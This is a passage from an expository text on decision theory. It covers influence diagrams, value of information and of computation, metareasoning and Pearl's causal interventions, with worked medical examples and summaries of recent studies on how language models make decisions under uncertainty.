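The best policy is to take action 1 if the finding is present and action 2 if it is absent. This policy is worth 0.39 × 2.08 + 0.61 × 4.38 = 3.48. A doctor who can't check for the finding should choose action 2, which is worth 3.00.

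The two actions are equally good when belief in the disease is 8/15, or about 0.53. The choice depends only on whether the doctor's belief is above or below that threshold, so the belief after seeing the finding could be off by several percentage points and the doctor would still choose correctly. This partly answers the critics who asked what use precise probabilities were, because some decisions don't need them and the utilities can be used to work out which ones do.

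### Turning utility into a probability

Cooper's main contribution is a way to solve such diagrams with a program that knows nothing about decisions. He turns the value node into an ordinary yes-or-no variable V, with this probability of being true:

P(V true | parents) = (utility + k₂) / k₁

Here k₁ is the largest utility minus the smallest, and k₂ is the negative of the smallest. In the example, k₁ is 10 and k₂ is 3, so the utilities 4, −1, −3 and 7 become probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 1. The decision also becomes an ordinary node. To evaluate an action, the program treats that action as observed and computes the probability that V is true. With the finding present, this is 0.615 × 0.7 + 0.385 × 0.2 = 0.508 for action 1 and 0.385 for action 2. Action 1 is better, with an expected utility of 10 × 0.508 − 3 = 2.08.

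The trick works because rescaling utilities linearly to lie between 0 and 1 does not change which decision is best. It also fits the utility axioms, under which an outcome's utility is the chance of winning that makes a gamble between the best and worst outcomes as desirable as that outcome. V represents winning the gamble.

Shachter and Peot (2013), in *Decision Making Using Probabilistic Inference Methods*, a reissue of a 1992 paper, reverse the question. They give every action the same prior probability, tell the program that V is true, and ask which action is most probable. In Cooper's example, this gives action 1 a probability of 57 percent and action 2 43 percent. By Bayes' rule, when the priors are equal, the probability of an action given V is proportional to the probability of V given the action, so the most probable action is also the best one.

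With either version, a program can use belief propagation, the junction tree method or simulation to make decisions as well as to update beliefs. Solving an influence diagram is also NP-hard, but Cooper points out that approximate methods may be enough. Some calculate upper and lower limits for a probability and tighten them over time. The program can stop as soon as one action's lower limit is above the upper limits for all the others.

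### Removing nodes

Shachter had already published a method that works on the diagram itself and shrinks it until only the value node is left. Applied to Cooper's example, it goes like this:

1. Reverse the arrow from B to C using Bayes' rule. B then has no children, so it can't affect the utility, and you can delete it. This leaves P(C | A) = 0.60 and P(C | not A) = 0.25.
2. Reverse the arrow from A to C, which gives P(C) = 0.39, P(A | C) = 0.615 and P(A | not C) = 0.262.
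3. A now points only to the value node. Average over it, which leaves the utilities 2.08, 0.85, 0.31 and 4.38 for the combinations of finding and action.
4. The utility now depends only on the action and on C, which the doctor knows. Keep the better action for each value of C and delete the decision.
5. Average over C, which leaves 3.48.

Node removal computes the best action for every possible observation at once, while Cooper's method finds it only for the observation at hand, using one query for each action. That is enough for a doctor treating one patient. When there are several decisions, Cooper's program in effect builds a decision tree as it goes and solves it without storing large tables of intermediate results. GeNIe, a commercial program for influence diagrams, still uses this approach by default.

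### Many decisions

Shachter describes a patient who may have herpes encephalitis, a brain infection that is usually fatal if untreated. The doctors first decide whether to take a sample of brain tissue and then whether to give a drug with serious side effects. As with the wildcatter, the solution starts with the last decision. Shachter and Peot then replace that decision with its best policy, written as an ordinary probability table, and move on to the decision before it.

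Solving for the decisions one at a time, from last to first, relies on the *no-forgetting* assumption, also called perfect recall. This means that at each decision, the decision maker remembers all earlier decisions and everything known when making them. In the diagram, each decision and its parents are also parents of every later decision, but people usually omit the extra arrows for readability.

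If a decision maker remembers every earlier fact and decision, the policy for the last decision can become very large. Zhang describes a model for treating acute abdominal pain in which the doctor makes ten decisions in sequence and sees six new facts before each one. By the last decision, the doctor knows 60 facts and 9 earlier decisions. Even if each has only two possible values, the policy for that decision needs 2^69 entries, or about 6 × 10^20. If it can use only the facts from the present and previous steps and the previous decision, it needs 2^13 = 8,192 entries.

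Dropping the assumption is often more realistic as well as less computationally demanding, since a robot may have little memory and the members of a team may be unable to tell each other everything. But the decisions may then have to be solved together. Suppose two people who can't communicate each choose a café or a library. Their utility is 10 if both choose the café, 6 if both choose the library and 0 otherwise. If the current plan is the library, changing only one person's choice lowers the utility to 0, so a program that improves one decision at a time will never switch to the café. Zhang found the weakest condition on the graph that guarantees that solving one decision at a time gives the best plan.

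Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) handle diagrams with or without perfect recall by translating them into *integer programs*. These are optimization problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, and good commercial software exists for solving them. The main unknowns are yes-or-no variables, one for each combination of what the decision maker might know and might do. A constraint allows exactly one action for each state of knowledge, and the software searches for the assignment with the highest expected utility.

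Their test problem is a turbine that an operator can inspect and then maintain. It has two decisions and nine chance variables, such as the condition of the turbine and of its sensor. The team generated 50 random versions for each number of values the chance variables could take, and allowed an hour and 16 gigabytes of memory for each version. With six possible values for every chance variable, the new method solved all 50 versions, averaging about five minutes each. Neither of two earlier translations solved any version with five or more values. On the wildcatter's problem with several tests to choose from, the new method handled seven tests and ran out of memory at eight, while the earlier ones handled six.

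The gain is large but depends on the problem. Terho and colleagues designed the method for diagrams with few decisions and many detailed chance variables, and they report that one of the older translations works very well on problems that repeat the same pattern over time. Solution time still grows exponentially with the number of nodes.

Integer programs can also optimize objectives other than expected utility, such as the average outcome in the worst 5 percent of cases. Optimizing that average can violate the independence axiom, so this is a practical option for users who side with Allais.

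### Giving a language model a utility function

People who ask a language model for advice seldom state their utilities. *UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) replaces the usual natural-language request with an influence diagram in which the model's answer is the only decision. The prompt defines the chance variables and the utility, then instructs the model to list candidate answers, estimate each part of their expected utility, and return the one with the highest.

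Marom tested this on film recommendations. Each model saw 100 films that a user had rated and picked ten from the next 50 for someone who wanted romantic comedies. The utility of a film was the rating the user would give it times the probability that it is a comedy times the probability that it is a romance. The table shows the share of the ten picks that belonged to both genres and had a rating of at least 4 out of 5:

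| Model | Request in words | Stricter request in words | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.418 | 0.421 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.532 | 0.518 | 0.578 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.417 | 0.449 | 0.496 |

All three models improved, though the test covered only 20 users. Part of the improvement may come from clearer instructions rather than better decision making. The formula specifies that a film must belong to both genres, which is how Marom scored the lists, but "comedy and romance movies" could also mean some of each. Marom scored only the final lists, so the scores don't show whether the probabilities behind them were accurate.

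### Inferring utilities from choices

You can also run the umbrella calculation backwards, from choices to preferences. Someone who starts carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain passes 1 in 11 behaves as if getting wet were ten times as bad as carrying it for nothing. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, apply this idea to four language models making medical diagnoses. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a disease and, separately, asked it to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer the decision. They then estimated how bad a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral would have to be to best explain the choices, allowing for some randomness. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in infants.

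The team also asked the models to state their own costs. The table shows how often a model's choice was the best one given the probability and the costs in question:

| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs inferred from its choices | Inferred costs, when the prompt gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
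| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities did not predict their behavior well. The scores in the middle column look much better, but some of them are easy to achieve. Several models deferred almost every time in some fields, and a very low penalty for deferring fits that behavior but shows little about how the models weigh errors.

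When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the inferred costs usually moved in the right direction, but often by too little or too much. In a minority of cases they moved in the wrong direction.

In expected utility theory, probabilities and utilities are separate, so learning a better probability should not change the utilities. But when the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less, as if deferring now had a lower utility. Yamin and colleagues predicted how much the true probabilities would improve each model's decisions. Their predictions had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement when they kept the utilities fixed, and 0.75 when they used utilities inferred from the new choices.

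## What information and further thinking are worth

The doctor in Cooper's example had only to choose a treatment. A real doctor can also order a test first, question the patient again, or let a diagnostic program calculate for longer. Pearl uses the term *control* for scheduling which source of information to consult next. The source may be outside the machine, such as a laboratory or the user, or inside it, such as a part of the network that the program has not yet updated. Consulting any source takes time or money and may change the final decision, so the theory used to choose the treatment can also be used to choose tests and calculations.

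### The value of information

The *value of information* of a variable is the expected utility of deciding after you observe it, minus the expected utility of deciding now, before counting the cost of the observation. In Cooper's example, the doctor's best choice without the finding (action 2) is worth 3.00 and the best policy with it is worth 3.48, so the finding is worth 0.48. The same calculation gives the value of observing the other variables:

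| What the doctor observes | Expected utility of the best policy | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.00 | 0 |
| The finding (C) | 3.48 | 0.48 |
| The bodily change (B) | 4.76 | 1.76 |
| The disease itself (A) | 5.80 | 2.80 |

The last row is the value of *perfect information*. A doctor who always knew the truth would get 4 from every patient with the disease and 7 from every patient without it, for an average of 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 7 = 5.80. No test for the disease can be worth more than 2.80. For the oil wildcatter who cares only about average earnings, the seismic report is worth $12,500, and knowing for certain what the hole contains would be worth $35,000.

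The value of information also depends on when the agent gets it. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of an online textbook, gives the example of an agent that hears a report of people leaving a building, can check for smoke, and then has to decide whether to call the fire department. Knowing whether somebody tampered with the alarm is worth 1.3 units if the agent learns it just before deciding whether to call, and 1.7 if it learns it before deciding whether to check for smoke.

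### Why free information cannot hurt

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. If you are betting on a horse, you could use its probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding it, or its probability given that fact and many others, and both are correct. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 with a short proof about decisions, which Torsell (2024) sets out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*.

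Let EU(a | e) be the expected utility of act a once you have seen the result e of some observation. If you don't look, you have to choose one act for all results, and you can expect

max over a of Σ P(e) EU(a | e), summed over e.

If you look first, you can choose a different act for each result, and you can expect

Σ P(e) × (max over a of EU(a | e)), summed over e.

The best act in the first expression is still available for every result in the second, so the second can't be smaller. The two are equal exactly when a single act is best whatever the result, so an observation has value only if some possible result would change what you do.

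According to Torsell, Frank Ramsey had already proved a result similar to Good's in a note that remained unpublished until Brian Skyrms found it in 1986, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a related argument about repeated bets in 1931.

The proof assumes that looking involves no loss in itself, that you will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act, and that looking does not change what the acts lead to. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* shows how the conclusion can fail. Suppose you want to read a crime novel for the suspense, and someone offers to tell you who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the suspense and make you prefer to read a biography, so you are better off refusing. You could count the lost suspense as a loss from looking, in which case the example violates the first assumption.

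In his harder case, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes you would take without a hint and puts $1 in that one. A friend who watched offers you a note naming the box with the money, but the note is right only 90 percent of the time. You are sure to get the dollar if you don't read the note, but if you read it, you will follow it and can expect only 90 cents. The contents of the boxes depend on how you would choose without the note. A disease doesn't depend on the doctor's choice in this way, so a doctor ordering a blood test can usually rely on Good's theorem. The theorem doesn't cover someone like prisoner A, who has a range of probabilities, because its proof needs a single probability for each result.

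### Tests that are worthless one at a time

In Cooper's example, the best action changes only when belief in the disease passes 8/15, or about 53 percent. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton 2013, a reissue of a 1991 paper) gives the general formula. If C is what you lose by acting when the hypothesis is false and B is what you gain by acting when it is true, the threshold is C / (C + B). Here C is 8, the loss from choosing action 1 for a patient without the disease, and B is 7, the gain from choosing it for a patient with the disease.

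Now suppose the doctor can order a weak test that is positive for half of the patients with the disease and 40 percent of those without it. The laboratory can repeat the test on new samples, and the results are independent given whether the patient has the disease.

| Number of tests | Belief in the disease if all are positive | Value of the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 51.0% | 0 |
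| 3 | 56.6% | 0.043 |

One or two positive results leave the doctor's belief below the threshold. Three positive results, which occur about 9 percent of the time, raise it above the threshold, and the doctor then gains by switching to action 1.

If each test costs 0.01, three tests cost 0.03 and are worth buying. Ordering them one by one and stopping at the first negative is better still, because it lowers the average cost to 0.016. But a program that evaluates only the next test will order none, because that test alone isn't worth its cost. This method, called *myopic* assessment, assumes that the decision maker will act right after one more observation. Heckerman and colleagues point out that the procedure violates this assumption, because after each observation it considers another.

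Builders of expert systems used myopic assessment anyway, because the number of possible test sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests. In 1991 there was little evidence on how much harm this does, and some of it was reassuring. In 1968 Anthony Gorry found that a myopic program for congenital heart disease diagnosed about as accurately as one that looked further ahead. Kalagnanam and Henrion proved that myopic assessment is optimal if utility is linear and each hypothesis determines its evidence exactly, but the weak test violates the second condition.

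Heckerman and colleagues propose a compromise. If any single test is worth more than it costs, the program orders the best one. Otherwise it ranks the tests by their individual net values and calculates the value of the first two together, the first three, and so on. If any of these sets is worth more than it costs, the program orders the top-ranked test and repeats the calculation after seeing the result.

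Calculating the value of a large set of tests normally requires going through every combination of results, which is 2^100 combinations for a hundred tests. Heckerman and colleagues avoid this by taking the logarithm of each likelihood ratio, which turns multiplication into addition. A positive weak test adds 0.22, a negative one subtracts 0.18, and the doctor should switch to action 1 once the total passes 0.54. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many independent quantities roughly follows a bell curve, so the program can look up the chance that the total passes 0.54. This gives a value of about 1.7 for a hundred weak tests. They would cost 1.00 in total at 0.01 each, but a myopic program would still not run the first.

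The method can miss a good combination that is not at the top of the ranking, and the bell curve is unreliable for small sets. *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009) describes a simpler approach that treats a fixed number of measurements as one step, with no deliberation between them. A step of three would be enough here.

### Measures that leave out utility

Pearl's chapter also considers *relevance-based* control, which takes less computation. The program picks a target variable, such as the disease, and looks for the observations most relevant to it, without considering what the doctor will do with the answer. The graph alone rules out some observations. Once the doctor knows about the bodily change B, d-separation makes the finding C irrelevant to the disease, so observing C has no value.

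The program must score the remaining observations, usually by the expected fall in *entropy*, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain outcome has 0, and a disease with probability 0.4 has 0.971. The expected fall is the *mutual information* that Chow and Liu used to find trees.

Measuring a finding's relevance by its mutual information with the disease requires no utilities, and the program does not have to find the best action for every possible result. Mutual information is also symmetric, so the program can set the disease to "present", run belief propagation, set it to "absent", run it again, and calculate the relevance of every finding in the network from those two runs. The measure is also sensible when the utilities are unknown or when many later decisions will depend on the same diagnosis.

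But uncertainty can fall without any change in the decision. The table adds an "exclusion test", which clears 40 percent of the patients who don't have the disease and never clears one who does:

| Observation | Expected fall in entropy (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| One weak test | 0.007 | 0 |
| The finding (C) | 0.090 | 0.48 |
| The exclusion test | 0.212 | 0 |

If the exclusion test clears a patient, belief in the disease falls to zero. Otherwise it rises to 52.6 percent, just short of the threshold. The doctor chooses action 2 either way, so the test is useless for this decision. A program that minimized entropy would choose the test over the finding, even though the finding is the only one of the three that can help.

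Entropy has another advantage when you have to choose a whole set of observations. If the observations are independent given the hidden variables, each one reduces entropy by less the more you have already made. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, use these diminishing returns to give the first efficient algorithm with a guarantee. With high probability, it finds a set that achieves nearly 1 − 1/e, or 63 percent, of the largest possible reduction. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless P = NP. This guarantee does not extend to value of information, which need not have diminishing returns. For example, the first two weak tests add no value and the third adds 0.043.

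### Thinking as an action

Calculation takes time, and delay can be as harmful as a wrong decision. Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* proposes that a program should weigh how much a calculation would improve the decision against the harm caused by the delay. A rough method can then be the rational choice, even for someone who accepts every axiom of utility theory, because the exact answer may come too late.

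Horvitz tested this in the Protos project. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, give the example of a 75-year-old woman in intensive care who suddenly has trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and gets no ventilator, her heart may stop. If she gets a ventilator she doesn't need, she could die of pneumonia while doctors wean her off it, which may take a long time. The program has to compute the probability of respiratory failure from a large network, and the longer it takes, the less a ventilator will help if she needs one.

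The program can't know what it will believe after more calculation, but it may know how much its estimate usually moves. The *expected value of computation* uses that knowledge:

EVC(t) = Σ P(belief will be b after time t) × max over a of u(a, b, t), summed over b, − max over a of u(a, b₀, 0)

Here b₀ is the present belief, and u(a, b, t) is the expected utility of taking action a after a delay of t when the belief is b. The program should keep computing while some t gives a positive EVC, and otherwise act. The formula has the same form as the value of information, except that the observation is the program's own future result.

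Suppose a program using Cooper's utilities has so far established only that the probability of the disease lies between 0.3 and 0.7. If it treats every value in that range as equally likely, it should act on the average, 0.5, and choose action 2. Suppose also that every 36 seconds of computing halves the range, that the narrower range is equally likely to lie anywhere within the old one, and that each 36 seconds of delay costs 0.1:

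| Further computing | Width of the range | Gain from a better decision | Cost of delay | EVC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 72 seconds | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 108 seconds | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

An instant exact answer would add 0.52, but computing time reduces that gain. The program should plan to run for about 72 seconds, recheck the formula as the range narrows, and stop early if the range no longer contains 8/15.

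In the Protos experiments, Horvitz and colleagues applied a version of Pearl's conditioning method to ALARM, a network of 37 variables for monitoring patients in intensive care. Fixing five variables breaks all the loops in ALARM and leaves 144 cases to solve. The program solves the most probable cases first, and after each one it can calculate upper and lower bounds on the final answer. At 12 seconds a case on a computer of the time, all 144 would take nearly half an hour, but the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds. In the examples Horvitz and colleagues tried, the program could settle on the right action well before it finished. They called these results preliminary, and they tested only one network, with one piece of evidence at a time.

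### Metareasoning

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a more general theory at about the same time, which they called rational *metareasoning*, or reasoning about what to reason about. They define the value of a computation c, given the present beliefs b, as

VOC(c, b) = the expected improvement in the decision from doing c and continuing optimally − the cost of c

*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) explains that the best strategy is always to do the computation with the highest value of computation (VOC) and to act once no computation has a VOC above zero. VOC is hard to calculate because it assumes the program continues optimally, which involves every computation that might follow. Russell and Wefald therefore used the myopic version, which assumes the program acts after one more step.

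Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, prove that whenever the myopic rule recommends more computation, so does the optimal one. The myopic rule may still stop too soon, as it does with the weak tests. They also prove that the optimal strategy performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of each computation. For Cooper's doctor, whose tests cost 0.01 each, this limit is 2.80 / 0.01 = 280 tests.

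That limit applies to the average. An unlucky program can rationally use more computing time on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose it has to choose between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose success rate is equally likely to be one third or two thirds. Simulating the uncertain option takes little computing time. After one success and one failure, the program's beliefs are the same as at the start, so if a simulation was worth running then, another is worth running now. The results could keep cancelling out for any length of time, though a long run of this is very unlikely.

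Hay and colleagues tried approximate rules based on this theory in the board game Go, where a program chooses a move by simulating many possible games. Programs had been using *bandit* algorithms, designed for gamblers who choose among slot machines and pay for every bad pull. Simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, so a program can examine unpromising moves more often. Programs using the new rules chose better moves than those using the standard bandit method.

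One objection to metareasoning is that working out which computation is worth doing is itself a computation, and its worth must also be decided. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes this problem as a regress in which each level of reasoning needs another above it to make it optimal.

One reply is to stop at the second level and use a rule that takes little computation, such as the myopic one. This isn't optimal, but a program can still do better than one that never considers when to stop. Another is to do the heavy computation in advance. Horvitz and colleagues suggested that a computer could use its idle time to measure how quickly its methods converge and store the results. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) had a program learn beforehand how to estimate the value of a computation, and reported near-optimal choices on three kinds of problem. The method remained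 useful in a simulated emergency even after they counted the time spent on metareasoning. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, ask how best to divide a fixed budget between planning a solution and carrying it out.

None of these replies shows how to build a machine that is optimal at every level, and the objection refutes any claim that one could be built this way. But metareasoning is still worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes.

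### Should a language model ask, or think longer?

Someone who asks an AI assistant to make an omelette for breakfast may not mention that they avoid dairy milk. The assistant can guess, or it can ask and use up the person's time. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built REVOIR, a system that uses value of information to decide whether to ask. A language model lists several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates answers to some candidate questions, works out what it would do after each answer, and scores the results against its guesses. It subtracts a penalty for the user's effort in reading and answering, and asks only if asking still scores higher than acting.

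On a benchmark of simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 percent of new users' preferences when its prompt included example users. A model trained specifically to ask good questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. An assistant that always asked did about 6 points worse than REVOIR. By Good's theorem, extra answers should not hurt an ideal reasoner. The examples in the prompt probably explain the difference, because without them REVOIR and the assistant that always asked performed about equally well, though REVOIR asked one eleventh as many questions.

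The researchers also compared value of information with entropy on 2,000 ambiguous questions of the kind people type into a search engine. With GPT-5.4-mini, methods for reducing uncertainty about the user's meaning gave nearly as many correct answers but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total, because it could allow for easy corrections. Language models played the users in both tests. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it could miss a series of questions that are useful only together.

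Ordinary reasoning models asked less when the researchers had them think harder, which suggests that the extra thinking went into the answer rather than into whether they had understood the question. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, found a similar weakness in how models divide up their thinking. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, showed the points for each question, and set a single limit on the total length of reasoning. A good exam taker would start with questions that earn many points for little work.

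The models mostly worked through the questions in order. The correlation between a question's position and the order of work was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation between a question's points and the effort spent on it was 0.00 on the shortest exams and 0.11 on the longest. On 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on 40 percent of the questions on average, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on 23 percent. Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the valuable questions. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may manage their time better.

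## Predicting the effects of an action

In the examples so far, the decision maker knew what each action would lead to. The doctor knew the utility of each treatment, and the wildcatter knew what a wet hole would earn. An agent that must predict the effects of its actions can use a Bayesian network, but only if its arrows represent more than probabilistic dependence.

Suppose the probability of a storm is 0.2, and a barometer's needle points low with probability 0.9 if a storm is coming and 0.1 if not. If you see the needle pointing high, the probability of a storm falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.72), or 2.7 percent. If you push the needle up with your finger, the probability stays at 20 percent. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a reissue of a 1994 paper, points out that Bayes' rule does not distinguish these cases, because both are represented as "the needle is high". A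 joint distribution determines how your beliefs should change after any observation, but not after an action.

### How Pearl changed his mind

Causes had a modest place in the 1988 book. Causal order keeps a graph sparse and also makes it stable, meaning that a change in the world alters only a small part of it. If you replace the barometer with one that is right 99 percent of the time, a network with an arrow from storm to needle needs a new table for the needle but keeps the 20 percent probability of a storm. If the arrow runs from needle to storm instead, the network stores the probability of a low reading and the probability of a storm after each reading. The new barometer changes all three numbers, from 26, 69 and 2.7 percent to 21, 96 and 0.3 percent. The causal direction is more convenient, but both networks give the right probabilities.

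In *Preface to the First Edition* (2013), an online copy of the preface to his book *Causality* (2000), Pearl says that when he began the 1988 book he was "working within the empiricist tradition", which treats probabilities as the foundation of knowledge and causes as a handy way to summarise patterns among them. By the time he wrote the preface, he believed that causal relations are fundamental and probabilities are their visible surface. In the 2016 interview, he illustrates the problem with predicting the effects of an action from correlations. Children's thumb size is highly correlated with their reading ability, but nobody would expect reading lessons to make thumbs grow.

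### Setting a variable

An *intervention* sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. Pearl writes it do(X = x). To predict its effects, take the network's product formula, delete the factor for the variable you are setting, and fix that variable at its new value:

P(x1, …, xn | do(Xj = x)) = the product of P(xi | parents of Xi) over every i except j, if xj = x, and 0 otherwise

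If an arrow runs from storm to needle, the probability of a storm together with a high reading is the probability of a storm, 0.2, times the probability of a high reading given a storm, 0.1. If you push the needle up, you drop the 0.1, and the probability of a storm stays at 0.2. In the graph, you remove the arrows into the variable you set and leave all the others.

If Holmes learns that his alarm sounded, his belief in a burglary rises from 1 to 57.9 percent. If he sets it off himself to test it, that belief stays at 1 percent, though he should still expect Watson and Gibbons to call. Setting a variable can affect only its descendants. If the variable has no parents, setting it and observing it have the same effect on your other beliefs.

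The rule depends on treating each table as a separate mechanism. Pearl (2019), in *Probabilistic Reasoning*, describes each variable as a function of its parents and some unobserved disturbance. Turning the sprinkler on by hand replaces the mechanism that normally controls it according to the season, and leaves the rain and the pavement working as before. The same approach covers combinations of actions. In Holmes's network of six yes-or-no variables, you can set each one to "yes", set it to "no" or leave it alone, which makes 728 possible interventions. The network's 12 numbers are enough to predict the effects of all of them.

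Real actions seldom affect only the variable they are meant to set. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, mention the horror story of a man who wishes for wealth on a monkey's paw and gets it through the death of his son. A more familiar example is a software upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones. Such an action needs its own node, with an arrow to each variable it affects directly.

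### The same data, opposite advice

The two barometer networks encode the same joint distribution, so no number of weather records could favour one over the other. But if you push the needle up, the network with an arrow from needle to storm gives a 2.7 percent chance of a storm, and the other gives 20 percent. You need to know how barometers work to decide which one to trust.

The choice is less obvious in medicine. Here are invented records of 200 patients, half of whom took a drug. The "marker" is some third fact about each patient:

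| | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Marker absent | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Marker present | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

Patients who took the drug did better in each group but worse overall, a pattern called *Simpson's paradox*. Whether a doctor should prescribe the drug depends on what marker was used to group the patients.

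Suppose it is a gene that makes recovery less likely and also makes patients more likely to be given the drug. The arrows run from the gene to the drug and to recovery, and from the drug to recovery. If the doctor gives the drug to everyone, the gene no longer affects who takes it, and half of all patients still have the gene. The recovery rate is then 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70 percent, compared with 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 40 = 60 percent if nobody takes the drug, so the doctor should prescribe it.

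Now suppose the marker is high blood pressure measured after treatment, and the drug raises it. The arrow then runs from the drug to the marker. If nothing else influenced who took the drug, the drug has no parents and the bottom row gives the right comparison, so the doctor should not prescribe the drug. Both graphs link every pair of variables, so both can reproduce the table exactly.

Some decision analysts thought that a carefully drawn decision tree was enough to solve such puzzles. In *Simpson's paradox and decision trees* (2000), Megiddo drew two trees for different circumstances and denied that causality was the key. Pearl replied that if the same data lead to two trees, whoever drew them must have used information from the story behind the data. The statistician Dennis Lindley argued that a tree needs only joint distributions and utilities. In his reply to Lindley, *On causality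 and decision trees* (2000), Pearl agreed that a distribution is all the tree needs. But the tree needs P(recovery | do(drug)), which nobody can derive from the records without causal knowledge. Lindley had already allowed that causation might matter when people use data to estimate a tree's probabilities, which concedes much of Pearl's point.

The calculation for the gene is an example of the *adjustment formula*:

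P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z), summed over the values z of X's parents

Often nobody has recorded the parents of X. The *back-door criterion* identifies other variables we can adjust for instead. They must not be descendants of X, and they must block every path from X to the outcome that starts with an arrow into X. For example, the season influences both the sprinkler and the rain, so simply comparing how slippery the pavement is with the sprinkler on and off gives a distorted estimate of the sprinkler's effect. If nobody recorded the season, adjusting for rain is enough, because the season affects the pavement only through the rain and the sprinkler.

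For harder cases, Pearl's 1994 paper gives three rules, now called the *do-calculus*. They state when you can ignore an observation, when you can replace an action with the matching observation, and when you can ignore an action. You check each condition by d-separation after removing certain arrows from the graph. Other researchers later proved the rules complete, so if you cannot use them to express an action's effect in terms of probabilities of observed variables, the graph and those probabilities do not determine the effect.

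### Do decisions already contain causes?

Influence diagrams avoided part of this problem. A decision node has no causes in the model, since any arrows into it only show what the decision maker knows. It therefore has no factor to delete, and treating an action as observed gives the same result as an intervention. That is why Cooper could evaluate treatments with an ordinary inference program.

Pearl objected that Howard and Matheson's influence diagrams need a separate node for every action. Someone diagnosing a faulty circuit would have to add a node for each component they might replace and each wire they might connect, although the circuit diagram already implies what these actions would do. He also complained that Howard and Matheson denied that the arrows had any causal meaning, although most analysts relied on that meaning in practice.

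*A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013), a reissue of another 1994 paper, defines causes in terms of decisions. It starts with the variables that would take the same values whatever you decided, which Heckerman and Shachter later called *unresponsive*. The variables in a set C are causes of X, relative to a set of decisions, if your decisions can change X but cannot do so without changing something in C, and no smaller set has this property. For someone deciding whether to smoke, smoking can be a cause of lung cancer. Their genotype has no cause under this definition, because no decision they face can alter it, but it would have one if gene therapy became available.

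Being unresponsive to a decision is a stronger condition than being independent of it. Suppose you bet on a fair coin. You win with probability 1/2 whether you choose heads or tails, so a diagram that leaves out the coin needs no arrow from your bet to winning, even though your bet affects whether you win. Heckerman and Shachter therefore defined a *causal influence diagram*, in which decisions cannot change any variable once its parents' values are fixed.

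Shachter and Heckerman say that decision analysis has always been causal because it is about choosing interventions, although the field long treated causal language as taboo. In their example, if you could choose to pay no income tax, you would have more money to spend, but learning that you will pay none suggests that you have lost your job.

Pearl thinks causal knowledge comes before any thought of decisions. In *Causation and decision* (Pearl, 2022), he argues this against Philip Dawid, who bases causal inference on decisions and represents each intervention as an extra variable. In the drug example, if you add a node for "the doctor sets the treatment", you have to say whether that node can affect the marker, and you can answer only if you already know whether the drug affects the marker. Pearl adds that we understand what it means for the moon to cause tides without imagining anyone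 moving the moon.

Pearl's model and Heckerman and Shachter's make the same predictions for any action that both include. Heckerman and Shachter's definition depends on what would happen under decisions you don't make, which is a causal question, so an analyst who uses it still needs more than probabilities. It suits someone with a short list of options, but Pearl's graph is more useful when a new option may come up after the model is finished.

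### Evidential and causal decision theory

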